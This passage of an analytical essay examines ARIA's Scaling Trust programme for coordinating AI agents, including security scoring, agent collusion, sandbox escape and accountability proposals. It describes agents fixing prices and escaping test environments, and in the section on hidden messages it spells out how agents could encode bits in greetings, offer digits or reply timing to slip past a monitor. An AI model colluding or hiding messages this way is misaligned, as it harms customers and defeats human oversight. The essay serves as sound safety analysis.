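Fast has the highest average, but it is dangerous. If each session involved one customer's bank records and every breach exposed them, Fast would expose 280 customers out of 1,000 and Careful would expose 20. Multiplying the two scores would still put Fast first, with 72% against 68.6%. If security counted for 60% of the average, Careful would come first, with 86.8 against 83.2. But choosing that weight means deciding how many completed tasks make up for a leak, and a hospital and a pizza shop would decide differently. With separate scores, each can set its own minimum for security and choose the most useful agent that meets it.

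Silent is secure because it never communicates with anyone. ARIA uses this kind of agent to explain why security alone is a poor goal.

A high security score can be misleading. An agent that breaks its policy in 3% of sessions has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 sessions without a failure, so a short test may miss the problem. The score also depends on how hard the red teams tried. If it measures only how often an agent breaks its policy, leaking a first name counts the same as leaking a year of bank transactions.

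Two agents could also get full marks on both scales while harming outsiders. If they agree to keep prices high, both run profitable businesses and neither leaks data. ARIA lists Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation as a related project and says the simulation explores collusion, among other things. To discourage price-fixing, the Arena would need either a rule against it in every agent's policy or a separate score for harm to others.

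The Arena could become a target, so ARIA asks its partners to prepare for agents that escape their test environment, steal competitors' strategies or use false identities to distort the rankings. The Hugging Face breach makes the risk of escape hard to dismiss. ARIA also plans an independent committee to advise on safety, including on challenges that might lead agents to develop dangerous abilities.

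### Whether coordination can be developed separately

ARIA argues that useful agents need to be aligned with their users, intelligent enough for the task, and able to coordinate with others. It leaves alignment and intelligence to the rest of the industry and believes that work on coordination can progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents.

Some of the earlier cases support this. Spending limits and the fish market's interface block bad actions no matter how an agent was built, and enforced rules reduced collusion in the Cournot market for every pairing of models.

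The claim is much weaker for requirement gathering. An agent that misunderstands what Dana wants is misaligned with her in the ordinary sense, and no later step can correct the misunderstanding. ARIA acknowledges this difficulty by asking how this component can avoid a loss of control when an agent has the wrong goal.

Intelligence is also hard to separate. An agent needs considerable skill to design a secure protocol, and some models make mistakes even when the rules favour simple honesty, as the Llama 3.1 agents did in their auction. Marro himself attributes the new possibilities in negotiation to the rapid improvement of language models.

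Better coordination can also make misaligned agents more dangerous. A firm that wants to cheat its customers benefits from a contract its partners in the fraud cannot break. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were already assigning work and signing messages, and better tools for both might have helped them.

ARIA can reasonably start with enforcement and verification, where the claim is strongest, but it cannot assume that secure coordination will also be safe. In its question-and-answer sheet, ARIA tells applicants that Scaling Trust is "not an AI safety programme" and that proposals focused too heavily on safety will be at a disadvantage, and it refers them to another of its programmes, Safeguarded AI. The results of the two programmes would therefore have to be combined before agents handled anything important.

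### Hidden messages and cartels

ARIA's thesis lists several risks. Agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans". Sensors that help verify what happens in the physical world could also make it easier to watch people. Early agents may leak private information, and people who cannot afford good agents may fall further behind.

The first worry conflicts with another part of the thesis, which lists *steganographic communication* among the new abilities that ARIA hopes to use. Agents communicating this way hide the true nature of their interactions from oversight. Encryption hides only what a secret message means, while steganography also hides that the message exists by placing it inside an innocent one.

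For example, two sellers' agents could agree that "hello" means 0 and "hi" means 1. Ten such choices in an email can represent any whole number from 0 to 1,023, which is enough to agree on a price in pounds. A monitor reading the email would see only pleasantries. A fixed message format leaves less room for such codes, but agents could still hide information in the last digits of their offers or in the time they take to reply.

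Hidden messages may have legitimate uses, such as protecting a negotiation from a hostile observer. But they would also help a cartel avoid detection, and ARIA doesn't explain how its tools would allow the first use and prevent the second.

Ordinary privacy creates a milder version of this problem. ARIA prefers that agents deal with each other directly, with no central platform that sees everything. This protects people like Dana, but regulators would lack central records like those investigators used after the Hugging Face attack. The parties could give an auditor a key to open their records after an incident, but the key would be valuable to thieves.

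ARIA expects to publish most of the work as open source. By default it will do so after 60 days, with delays for newly discovered weaknesses. This lets outsiders find mistakes in the tools, but it also makes the tools available to people who want to misuse them.

### Who sets the rules, checks the work and pays for harm

Under ARIA's approach, the parties mostly negotiate their own rules, and proofs or hardware check whether the parties followed them. The thesis leaves open who should decide the rules for the whole system and how regulation should apply. Two proposals from Google DeepMind researchers, which start from different problems, address these questions more directly.

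In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues consider whether general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. Testing each agent separately would then miss the most important risks. They propose placing agents in markets that are fully or partly closed off from the human economy, so that a failure inside does less damage outside. The market's designers would set its rules, with audits, reputation records and human oversight as checks. They treat liability for harm caused by a group as a matter for law and regulation.

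*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) starts with a single handover of work. The party that delegates a task sets the limits in a contract and checks the result. A task that is too hard to check should be split until each part can be verified. When work passes down a chain, each agent checks the agent it delegated to and sends signed evidence back up. At certain points, an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

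Suppose the carrier's agent in the office move hires a second firm, which drops the server cabinet and causes £20,000 of damage. Under the delegation proposal, the carrier would already have accepted responsibility for its subcontractor, or its agent would have had to ask before hiring one. In a closed market, the operator's records would help establish what happened, and who pays would depend on the law. A smart contract like those Marro's agents wrote could pay out the carrier's deposit at once, but if the deposit was £600, the company would still have to recover the other £19,400 from a person or firm, because an agent has no legal duty to pay and usually no money of its own.
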